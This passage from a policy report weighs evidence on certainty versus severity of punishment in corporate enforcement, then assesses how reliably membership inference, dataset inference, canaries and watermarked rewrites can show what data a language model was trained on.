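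A small change to the sums in Becker's model shows what follows. Let d be the detection probability, s the chance that a detected violation ends in the penalty F, and C the cost of exposure itself, which the offender bears even if no penalty follows. Breaking the rule stops paying when

d(C + sF) ≥ G

where G is the gain, as before. Suppose that exposure would cost a company €30 million in lost business, that the fine is €20 million, and that half of detected violations end in a fine. Detection then costs the company €40 million on average. Doubling the fine raises that to €50 million, an increase of a quarter, while doubling the detection probability doubles the whole expected loss. If exposure costs nothing, the two changes are equally effective again.

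The extra effect of detection in this calculation therefore depends on exposure being harmful in itself. It does not require the offender to be impulsive or to miscalculate, so it could hold for a company. A consumer business with a reputation to lose might have a large C, while a developer that sells to a few customers who care only about performance might have a very small one.

Another explanation is that offenders misjudge their odds of being caught. In a review of studies, the research firm NSI (2024) stresses that the perceived risk of punishment often differs widely from the real one. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), an article about Chalfin and McCrary's review, people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If offenders think they have almost no chance of being caught, even a small increase in that chance can have a large effect on them. A company's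 lawyers may not make the same mistake.

### Reviews of corporate crime

The research on companies is thinner and much messier. The largest synthesis is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that publishes reviews of social policy. Simpson and colleagues looked for any study, published or not, of whether legal measures reduce offences by companies or by staff acting for them, such as price-fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces. They summarised 106 studies and converted the results into effect sizes, which put different measurements on a common scale so that they can be averaged.

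The review sorted the measures into groups. "Punitive sanctions" covered fines, prosecutions, guilty verdicts and jail sentences. "Regulatory policy" covered anything meant to make discovery more likely, such as more inspections or a larger agency budget. "Multiple treatments" covered studies that combined several measures that could not be separated. The table shows the review's averages for companies from studies that compared them at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. If the 95% interval, the range of plausible values, includes zero, the apparent effect could be chance. Correlations and differences between groups are on different scales, so their sizes should not be compared.

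| Measure | Type of result | Number of results | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
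| Multiple treatments | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions had no reliable effect on companies. Regulatory policy had a large effect in the eight results that compared groups and none in the eighteen that used correlations. Simpson and colleagues conclude that regulatory policy had no significant company-level effect, which contradicts their own figure for the eight. Across all the groups in the review, 16 of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Effects tended to be larger in older studies and those with weaker designs. Simpson and colleagues call the findings "inconclusive", which seems right.

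The table does not show whether certainty matters more than severity, because its average for punitive sanctions combines measures of how likely a prosecution is, which belong under certainty, with measures of how large the fines are. Comparing punitive sanctions with regulatory policy, which is about discovery, therefore does not separate the two effects.

Studies of companies also usually rely on official records, which Simpson and colleagues warn contain only discovered violations. These studies therefore reveal less about companies that hide their violations well. An agency that doubles its inspections will probably find more violations even if companies are behaving better. It may also send its inspectors to companies it already distrusts. Both effects would make inspections look useless, or even harmful, in a simple correlation, and may partly explain the negative figure in the table.

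Much the same team published a shorter meta-analysis two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result did not hold across all types of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The criminologist John Braithwaite, replying in the same journal with *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), considers these conclusions credible within the limits of the data and attributes the result for inspections to "detection-driven deterrence".

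Those limits are considerable. An evidence map from the research funder 3ie gives the more cautious review, by Simpson and colleagues, a high confidence rating and the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues a low one. Several of the same researchers later used their own data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) to argue that meta-analysis is problematic when a concept is as loosely defined as corporate crime. For example, a false tax return and a chemical spill may have little in common except that a company was responsible.

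The good results for combined measures resemble those Nagin describes in street crime. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, the police called youth gangs to meetings and warned that any serious violence would bring every available penalty on the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. This raised both certainty and severity, but only for one kind of offence. Early evaluations of similar schemes elsewhere reported striking reductions, but later evaluations found much smaller ones.

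### Inspections, fines and publicity

Studies of particular industries are more informative than the averages. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces the agency had not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% further at the inspected workplaces (confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections harmed sales or employment.

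The study was not quite a randomised trial, because Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the original draw and had to build the comparison group by matching. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate, although it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study also measures how an inspection changes the workplace that receives it, whereas deterrence in Becker's sense is the effect on everyone else who might be inspected next.

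In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases about serious violations to newspapers near the offending workplace. It used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Cases just above and just below a cutoff are usually much alike, so comparing them isolates the effect of the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. The trade site Talking Biz News puts the improvement at 73%.

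Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. In the earlier formula, the press releases raised C, the cost of exposure, without changing the fine. They may also have reminded managers that inspectors were active, so the effect may reflect both severity and certainty. The effect also depended on local conditions, and according to a summary from the American Economic Association, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce it today.

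Reviewers disagree about whether inspections work without fines. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, by a team from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, assessed 43 studies and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. According to *Canadian HR Reporter*, the team concluded that inspections without penalties do not. Advisory visits had no effect on injuries either. These findings fit Nagin's point that the consequence has to be unpleasant, but they are hard to reconcile with the recommendation from Schell-Busey and colleagues that regulators combine inspections with a cooperative or educational element.

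According to the 2013 Cochrane review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, the effect of fines is uncertain, and the evidence is of low to very low quality. More recent work is more favourable to inspections. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (2026) includes a meta-analysis by Andersen and colleagues in which inspections were associated with 35% lower odds of breaking safety rules, with an interval from 17% to 50%. Overall, the case that inspections improve compliance is fairly good, and the case that they must be backed by fines to do so is plausible but weaker.

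### Certainty against severity at polluting plants

Water pollution offers a more direct test, because under the US Clean Water Act companies report their own discharges, usually every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. Other plants reacted almost as strongly as the fined plant. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since companies that see a neighbouring plant fined conclude that the regulator is serious about enforcement.

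The regulator already knew about most of these violations because the mills had reported them. The uncertainty was about whether it would act, and a single fine changed what everyone expected. For obvious violations, this supports the rival explanation that enforcement is weak because the authority fails to act.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) is the first systematic comparison of the two for polluters. It covers chemical plants, measuring certainty by how often the authorities imposed sanctions and severity by how large those sanctions were. When both were high, each reduced pollution, and certainty was more effective. When both were low, raising either increased pollution.

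A 2014 draft of the paper starts with 508 large plants between 1995 and 2001 and compares what each discharged with what its permit allowed. Raising either the certainty or the severity of punishment did more good when the other was higher. This also holds in Becker's model, where the benefit of a higher chance of punishment is proportional to the fine. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that small penalties may fail because they annoy managers who would otherwise have complied out of a sense of duty, but are too small to frighten them. Or plants may decide that the danger has passed once the regulator has punished somebody else.

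The draft also shows how rarely the favourable conditions occurred. Earnhart and Friesen estimated how each plant would respond, month by month, to sanctions against other plants. More frequent sanctions against others significantly reduced pollution in 10% of cases and increased it in 70%. Larger sanctions against others reduced it in 31% of cases and never significantly increased it. So at the enforcement levels that most plants faced, larger sanctions deterred other plants better than more frequent ones did. Larger sanctions against the plant itself, however, significantly increased its pollution in almost 99% of cases, while more frequent ones had no significant effect in 99% of cases and reduced it in the rest. These results appeared with only one of their three measures of enforcement, and the other two showed no effect. Basing policy on the finding that certainty matters more than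 severity would be unwise, but the interaction between the two is worth taking seriously.

### Companies that calculate and managers who do not pay

None of this research covers AI developers, so applying its findings to them is an argument by analogy. The subjects were people with criminal records, young men, employers in dangerous industries and factories that discharge waste. Inspectors can visit thousands of similar factories and count similar violations year after year, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and nobody has a record of how often they break the rules.

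Severity probably matters more to companies than to burglars. According to the National Institute of Justice, longer sentences fail to deter partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A large company has lawyers who can look up the maximum fine. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Friesen and Earnhart (2012) gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at companies regulated under the Clean Water Act. The managers were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and to its likelihood, as Becker's model predicts for a risk-neutral company. Some laboratory experiments that Earnhart and Friesen cite in their draft found that severity had the stronger effect.

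Nagin concludes that added severity does little once a punishment is already heavy. But a $1 million cap on fines is a very light punishment for a company with billions in revenue, and that is where a heavier penalty should make the most difference. His conclusion about decades in prison is therefore a weak argument against raising the cap. His remark that a certain penalty must still hurt is more relevant here.

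The decision to skip a test is made by a manager, perhaps to meet a launch date that affects a bonus or a promotion, but if the regulator finds out, the shareholders pay the fine. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to white-collar crime, notes that prosecutors pursue individuals in only 27% of the cases where they reach a leniency agreement with a company. If the manager is not punished, a larger corporate fine affects the decision only indirectly, through bosses and directors who want to avoid it.

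The same objection applies to detection. Catching more violations does not deter a manager who loses nothing when the company is caught. But a manager who is exposed can lose a job or a good name even when prosecutors do nothing, which may be why exposure sometimes works where fines on the company do not. Simpson and colleagues suggest something similar, borrowing the economist Kenneth Boulding's image of a corporation as an elephant that plods along without noticing its riders, whereas an individual manager may know the regulator personally and fear a reprimand. In their review, regulatory policy had a more consistent effect on individuals than on companies, though only a few small studies support that. A company's losses also fall more directly on the people in charge when they own a large share of it, as start-up founders often do.

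Some laws punish individuals directly. Under the Clean Water Act, an employee who deliberately falsifies a discharge report can go to prison. Earnhart and Friesen cite this as a reason they trust the plants' self-reported figures.

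## Can a finished model reveal what it was trained on?

A regulator that distrusts a factory's discharge reports can sample the river. The nearest equivalent for a rule on training data is to test the finished model. Training leaves faint statistical traces in the model, and researchers have spent about a decade building tests that look for them. A reliable test would let an author or a regulator discover a violation without the developer's help.

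### Testing a single text

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicted the words that actually came:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of words, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave each actual word, given the words before it. A model that gave every actual word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Each step of training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a batch of texts, so a text in the training data usually ends up with a slightly lower loss than it would have had otherwise. In membership inference, a tester therefore measures the loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss falls below some threshold.

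The tester cannot see what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the text. Nursery rhymes and standard legal notices have a low loss in almost any model because their words are easy to predict. Researchers have tried several corrections. One test compares the loss with the size of the text after ordinary file compression, since predictable texts compress well. Another uses only the least predictable words, and a third measures whether the loss rises when the tester swaps in synonyms or typing errors. The strongest tests compare the model with "reference models", some trained on the text and some not.

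In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well the strongest kind of membership inference attack works. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on as many as 50 million web texts each. Each reference model trained on a random half of a fixed pool, so about half the models had trained on any given text. To judge whether a new model had trained on a text, they compared its loss on that text with the typical loss of the reference models that had trained on it and of those that hadn't.

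They measured the test's success by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it rates a random text from the training data as more likely to be in that data than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained with the usual single pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to test. The test did better when the data was repeated, with an AUC of 0.744 for a model that went through half the data twice, against 0.620 for one that went through all of it once.

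Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. An outsider could rarely do as well, because the method involves training 128 models similar to the suspect one.

Hayes and colleagues worked with models that are small by current standards. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 32 billion weights from the OLMo 2 family, whose training data is public. It evaluated 18 tests that don't require training a comparable model from scratch. The tests that reached the best AUC, 0.68, included the old comparison with file compression. Detection improved as models grew to 13 billion weights and then levelled off.

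The one exception was a collection of school maths problems written for training, on which the five best tests averaged an AUC of 0.97 for the largest model. Maths discussions from ordinary websites were no easier to detect than other text, and the number of times each problem appeared in the training data did not explain the difference.

The smaller, chosen sets of examples that developers use late in training can be hard to detect. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained an OLMo 3 model on more than 2.5 million such examples. The best of their 12 main tests had an average AUC of 0.529, where 0.5 is chance, and maths examples were no easier to detect than the rest. In a smaller experiment, one test averaged 0.80 when the model trained on 10,000 examples and 0.50 when it trained on 100,000. Detection therefore works best on small training runs, but the new laws cover the developers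 that do the largest ones.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that a leading test had scored well because it was telling old articles from new ones. The test had an AUC of about 0.7 on a popular benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles written before a model's training with articles written afterwards. On articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Maini and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's older articles with Wikipedia text that the developers had deliberately kept out of training, and the AUC was still 0.7.

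### Testing a whole collection

Maini and colleagues proposed a method called dataset inference, which tests a collection of texts instead. Suppose a novelist believes a developer trained a model on her books. A neutral party, such as a court-appointed expert, would proceed as follows.

1. The novelist supplies a suspect set, such as passages from her published books, and an unseen set, such as passages from drafts she never published. The two must be the same kind of writing, and the developer must have had no way of obtaining the drafts.
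2. The expert divides each set into two parts, A and B, and runs 52 membership tests on every passage in the A parts. Many of the tests are variations on one another.
3. Using these scores, the expert fits a linear model, a weighted sum that comes out near 0 for suspect passages and near 1 for unseen ones. The fitting gives more weight to the tests that separate the two sets best, since different tests work on different kinds of writing.
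4. The expert applies the same weighted sum to the B parts, so that each passage there gets a single score. If the developer used the books, the suspect passages should score closer to 0.
5. A t-test compares the average scores of the two sets. It produces a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the model had trained on neither set and they differed only by luck. Maini and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.1 as a detection.

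Averaging makes this more powerful than testing one text. Suppose training moves a passage's score by a tenth of the normal spread between passages. The AUC for single passages is then about 0.53, roughly what Zhang, Liu and Wei found. With 100 passages in each set, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 24% of the time. With 1,000 in each set, that falls to about 1.3%, and the expert would report a detection.

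Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models, using 20 kinds of text from the Pile, the models' public training collection. When they compared training data with data held back from training, the p-value was below 0.1 for every kind of text. A thousand passages were enough in every case, and about a hundred were enough in more than half. They got no false detections when they compared two sets of held-back data, but that check used only 500 passages per set, and a smaller sample makes any detection less likely.

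The threshold of 0.1 is also generous, because even if all the assumptions hold, up to one innocent comparison in ten will fall below it by chance. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many companies do not show to customers. Maini and colleagues assume that a court or police force could obtain them.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid that last requirement in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*. They use fine-tuning, a service several companies sell that lets customers train a model a little further on their own texts. The researchers fine-tune a model on some of the suspect texts and compare its answers before and after. The answers change more if the model was already trained on that material. The method reached an AUC of 0.979 on one small Pythia model, and in a trial on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 it separated books known to be in the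 training data from books known not to be. They estimate that such a check costs about $156. The method still needs unseen texts of the same kind, and the company could change or withdraw its fine-tuning service.

### False accusations

Averaging over many passages makes any difference between the two sets easier to detect, whatever its cause. If the drafts are slightly clumsier than the published books and this shifts their average score by a tenth of the normal spread, 1,000 passages in each set will give the same p-value of 1.3% even if the developer never trained on the books. More passages would lower the p-value further and make the false conclusion look more certain.

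An earlier form of dataset inference was designed for models that sort inputs into categories. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this method could wrongly identify a company's model as stolen when the company had trained it on separate data of the same kind.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, found similar mistakes in the newer method, which two of them had helped to develop. They shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger, fine-tuned a model on some of them and applied the test to others that the model had never trained on. The test wrongly reported a detection in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Although the posts came from one author and were split at random, the differences in subject between posts were enough to cause the error. Zhao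 and colleagues warn that a dishonest claimant could deliberately choose mismatched texts to frame a developer.

Their solution is to generate the unseen set. They train a small text generator on part of the author's work and have it write new endings for other passages. The real endings become the suspect set. Because generated text is never quite like the original, they also train two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. One sees only the text, and the other also gets the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does clearly better, the scores must contain information that the text alone does not, which suggests that the model was trained on the work.

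The new method gave the right answer for the blogger and for all 16 kinds of text from the Pile, using a stricter threshold of 0.05. Four of the 16 collections kept out of training had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have counted as false detections under the 2024 threshold.

### Three methods on 25 models

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports the most realistic comparison so far of methods an outsider could use to tell whether a developer trained a model on a benchmark. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and training on the questions makes a model's score meaningless. The paper tests the original dataset inference, the version with generated texts, and a newer method called CoDeC.

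CoDeC puts another example from the same collection in front of each text. The example usually helps a model predict the text by showing its style and format, but a model that trained on the collection gains little and may even predict worse. The score is the share of texts on which the example made the prediction worse. A score above 0.8 counts as a detection, one below 0.6 as a clean result, and anything in between as inconclusive.

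Zarzecki and colleagues tested these methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights, in cases where they knew the right answer. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, with inconclusive results counted as failures.

| Models and texts | Original dataset inference | Version with generated texts | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, with 2,000 texts from each collection | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
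| OLMo 2, with standard benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, with medical exam questions | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, with late-stage training data | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The original method did well on Pythia, the kind of model on which Maini and colleagues had developed it. It failed on OLMo 2 because the comparison texts differed in kind from the texts being tested. Benchmarks have a training part and a testing part, and Zarzecki and colleagues used the testing part as the unseen set. OLMo 2 had trained on the training part of a benchmark of school maths problems and on nothing from two other benchmarks. Dataset inference reported a detection for the training parts of all three, on all three sizes of model, so only three of its nine detections were correct. Someone who answered "not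 trained on" every time would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two parts of a benchmark differ in difficulty or style, as the published books and clumsier drafts would.

The version with generated texts failed mainly because the generator had too little to learn from. Trained on only 2,000 texts, it wrote endings that a simple classifier could easily tell from real ones, so the membership scores added almost nothing. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each collection, correct results on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few authors have written that much. Small collections also hurt the original method, which missed most of the late-stage training data in several of the Polish models, where some sets had little more than 1,000 examples.

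CoDeC gave nearly identical scores to the training and testing parts of the same collection, so it could not show which part a developer had used. Zarzecki and colleagues think it is more useful for comparing companies. They applied CoDeC and dataset inference to commercial models. Google's Gemma 3 had unusually low CoDeC scores and was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on the maths problems. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those problems, although nobody outside the company can check.

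### Can anyone know the error rate?

In these experiments, the researchers knew what each model had trained on, so they could count the test's mistakes. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can do this for a commercial model. In a dispute, the false positive rate that matters is the chance that the test would have flagged this developer's model if it had trained on everything except the disputed texts. To measure that, someone would have to retrain the model many times without those texts. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or the training recipe, and retraining would be prohibitively expensive even for the developer. Hayes and colleagues could do something similar only because their models were small.

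Testers therefore check how often the test raises a false alarm on texts that the developer certainly did not use, which is easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues find fault with each source of such texts. Articles published after the model's training cover different events from earlier ones. Articles from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but an author can then test only work from those few weeks, which the developer may have missed if it copied the website a year earlier. Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues recommend, tend to be less polished than the final version.

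Publication creates a deeper problem, because a model can learn about a published work from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The developer's model will still predict the text with "Harry Potter" in it much better than the same text with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan sites use the real name. A test based on this comparison would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books. An author who compares her published work with something she never published faces the same problem, however carefully she matches the two.

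The method with generated texts doesn't solve this, because the real ending of a famous passage may appear in reviews and essays while the generated one appears nowhere. A model could therefore favour the real ending without having trained on the book. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of positive results that are wrong. The method uses estimates of the probability that each text was left out of training, and Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to these estimates when nobody can check them against the real training data.

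The objection is weaker for obscure material. Few other websites quote a little-read trade newsletter or a company's internal manuals, so publishing them hardly changes the rest of the training data. The objection also concerns what should convince a judge. Zhang and colleagues accept planted random strings, watermarks and long passages that a model reproduces word for word as proof. An investigator deciding which company's files to open can work with weaker evidence.

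### What a positive result is worth

How strongly a positive test result indicates a violation depends on how common violations are. If 5% of 1,000 developers break a data rule, a test with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 30 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 innocent developers. Only 30 of the 125 positive results, or 24%, are correct.

Zarzecki and colleagues got similar rates with the original dataset inference. With the Polish models excluded, it flagged 19 of the 33 cases in which a model had trained on the texts (58%) and 6 of the 45 in which it had not (13%). The next table shows what share of positive results would be correct for a test that catches 60% of violators.

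| Share of developers that break the rule | False positive rate of 10% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 76% |
| 20% | 60% | 94% |
| 50% | 86% | 98% |

If half of all developers broke the rule, the same weak test would be right about six of every seven companies it flagged. A claimant who already has other reasons to suspect a developer is in a similar position. When violations are rare, lowering the false positive rate helps more than catching more violators. If 5% of developers broke the rule, a test that caught every violator but kept the 10% false positive rate would still be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the companies it flagged.

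If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, 65% of the developers that failed both would be guilty. But if the first result was wrong because the unseen set was badly matched, a second test with the same texts will probably be wrong too.

Fines based on a test like this would deter fairly well, because violators would be six times as likely to be punished as innocent companies. But three-quarters of the fined companies would have done nothing wrong, which no court should accept. The test is much more attractive as a way of choosing whom to investigate. An authority that inspected developers at random would find a violator in one inspection out of 20, while one that followed up positive results would find one in about four. Following up only positive results would still miss the 20 violators who passed the test.

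### Developers who change the data first

All these figures rest on the assumption that the developer used the texts more or less as the author wrote them. Even ordinary data preparation weakens the traces. Developers often remove duplicate texts to save money, and Maini and colleagues found that dataset inference gave weaker results on models trained on deduplicated data.

A developer who wants to hide a violation can also alter the data before training on it. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using a clinic's records. After the alterations, a strong membership test gave the clinic's real records weaker signs of training than unrelated, machine-written ones. Huang and colleagues propose comparing the vocabulary and content of a model's output with the owner's data as a whole, and this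 method still worked after the alterations in trials with medical and legal data. Those trials involved fine-tuning a model on one specialised collection, where the data's influence should be far easier to detect than in the general training of a large model.

This matters for deterrence because the test is more likely to catch careless developers than those who break the rules deliberately. Developers with the most to hide have the most reason to disguise their training data, so the detection probability could be lowest for the worst violations.

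### Which rules these tests can serve

Copyright is the most promising use of these tests, at least for owners of large collections. A newspaper with thousands of articles, and perhaps unpublished ones on similar subjects, could use dataset inference to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the expense. A poet with forty published poems could not. A patient also could not learn whether a model was trained on her medical record, because tests of a single text are not much better than chance. These tests will therefore do little to help enforce personal data laws, such as the one used against Clearview, when a complaint concerns one person's data.

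These tests can indirectly support disclosure rules. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and if a test indicated that a developer had used a large collection missing from its summary, the Commission would have a reason to ask questions. The tests are less suited to checking claims about safety. A developer that trained a model on the questions of a public safety test could report an excellent score, and someone would need to show that it had used those particular questions. Zarzecki and colleagues found that none of the three methods could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used.

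A finished model cannot show whether its developer followed scale rules or most procedure rules. Its predictions indicate how capable it is, which gives only a rough idea of how much computing power went into it. They don't show whether staff ran a safety test, or when. A rule requiring developers to keep certain research on dangerous viruses out of the training data might be an exception, because dataset inference could reveal that a company had included it. A negative result would not show that the company had complied, however, because the test misses so many real cases. The inspector would also need access to the model, which for systems that companies use only internally means first gaining entry to the company.

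## Do planted marks or memorised passages make better proof?

Membership tests make poor courtroom proof because nobody knows how often they would wrongly implicate a developer that never trained on the text. A publisher can avoid this problem by marking its text before anyone copies it, because the publisher then knows the odds of a false match in advance. It can also try to get a model to reproduce a passage too long to be a coincidence.

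### Random strings

A canary is a random, unique string that an owner puts in its data to check later whether a model predicts the string suspiciously well. A newspaper could hide one in a web page's code, where readers never see it but a program that copies the page picks it up.

Suppose the newspaper draws one string at random from a list of N = 1,000, publishes it and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never used the page, the published string is equally likely to land in any position. It has a 1/N chance of ranking first, which is 1 in 1,000. Its chance of ranking among the first k gives the test's error rate:

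false positive rate = k/N

The model may predict some strings unusually well, such as those with repeated digits. This doesn't affect the error rate, because the newspaper chose its string at random and only k strings can fill the first k places in any ranking. So nobody has to retrain the model to learn that rate.

Several weak results can also combine into stronger evidence. If the newspaper plants a separate string in each of ten articles, each string has a 1 in 2 chance of ranking in the better half of its list without training. The chance that all ten do so is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

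An error rate this low makes a positive result much more reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, only 24% of the positive results were correct. If the test had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent developers, about 97% would have been correct.

The arithmetic holds only if the draw was random and the string influenced nothing else on the web. An invented name or slogan might catch on, and a model could then learn it from other people's pages. The owner must also be able to prove which string it drew. Otherwise, it could pick whichever string happens to score best on the model and claim to have planted it. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes that owners put a record of their marks in sealed escrow before publishing.

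A bigger weakness is that random strings look like junk, so a developer can find and remove them fairly easily, as German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) point out in *LexiMark*. A model trained on trillions of words may also learn nothing from a string that appears only once. The formula limits false accusations but does not show how many violators the test will catch.

### Marks hidden in the wording

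A less conspicuous mark lies in the choice of words. Some programs add a watermark to the text a language model writes. Before each word, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the program nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use this technique to turn a whole collection of documents into something like a canary:

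1. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different secret key each time.
2. The owner picks one version at random to publish and keeps the others private.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner measures how well it predicts the published version of each document, compared with its average for the private versions.
4. A paired t-test across all the documents gives the chance of seeing so large a preference if the developer never used the published versions.

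This avoids the trouble with unpublished drafts, because every version has the same meaning and comes from the same process. Rastogi and colleagues argue that it also avoids the Harry Potter problem, since a review that discusses the published text should help a model predict all the versions equally. That seems right for a review that paraphrases, but one that quotes the published text would still make that version easier to predict than the others.

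The researchers tested the method by training a model with 1 billion weights on a further 6.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed four marked benchmarks into this text, each making up less than 0.001% of the total and appearing only once. The method detected all four, with p-values from 0.0007 down to 0.000007. Ordinary dataset inference detected two at most, and tests of single texts did no better than guessing. The method made no false detections at the usual threshold of 0.05, either on models that had never trained on the marked questions or on questions with the same marks that the researchers had left out of training.

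About 600 questions were enough to reach a p-value near 0.001. In another trial, 44 newsletter posts were enough when the test treated each paragraph as a separate document, so small publishers could use the method.

The experiment was far smaller than a commercial training run, which uses trillions of words. The evidence weakened as Rastogi and colleagues added unmarked text, though more slowly beyond about 4 billion tokens. They expect larger models to memorise more and so be easier to test, but they did not train one. Like dataset inference, the method needs the model's probabilities.

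Publishers would also have to let a machine rewrite their work. When 40 researchers reviewed machine-written versions of their own abstracts, 28 found them acceptable or better than the originals, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major ones. Novelists would probably be harder to satisfy. German and colleagues change less, replacing a few words in each sentence with rarer synonyms. In their trials, detecting training took six marked records, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. But they choose the synonyms by rule and check for them with ordinary membership tests, so the simple 1/N calculation does not apply.

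### The 73% figure

Weinberg estimates that planted marks in general would reveal 73.4% of violations on a model with 7 billion weights, at a false positive rate of 1%. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes the owner marked 10% of its documents. Weinberg trained no models and drew the test scores from a formula based on earlier studies of memorisation.

The figure does not fit the simulation's other results. The average score in that condition was 2.35, barely above the 2.33 threshold for detection at a 1% false positive rate, so only about half the scores should exceed the threshold. The middle column of this table gives Weinberg's detection rates for the largest simulated model at a 5% false positive rate. The last column gives the corresponding rates at 1%, assuming normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the spread in the simulation.

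| Share of the owner's documents marked | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43.8% | 20% |
| 1% | 55.2% | 29% |
| 5% | 69.9% | 44% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 53% |

Even the lower figures are doubtful. An owner can mark every document it publishes, but the simulation cannot show what happens when those documents are a tiny part of the developer's training data. Two of the four terms in its formula depend only on the size of the model and the type of mark, so the formula produces a signal even without marks. With no marked text in the training data, it would still flag the largest model about a quarter of the time at the 5% threshold. The trial by Rastogi and colleagues is a much better guide because it used real training, with marked text below 0.001% of the total.

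### Passages a model can recite

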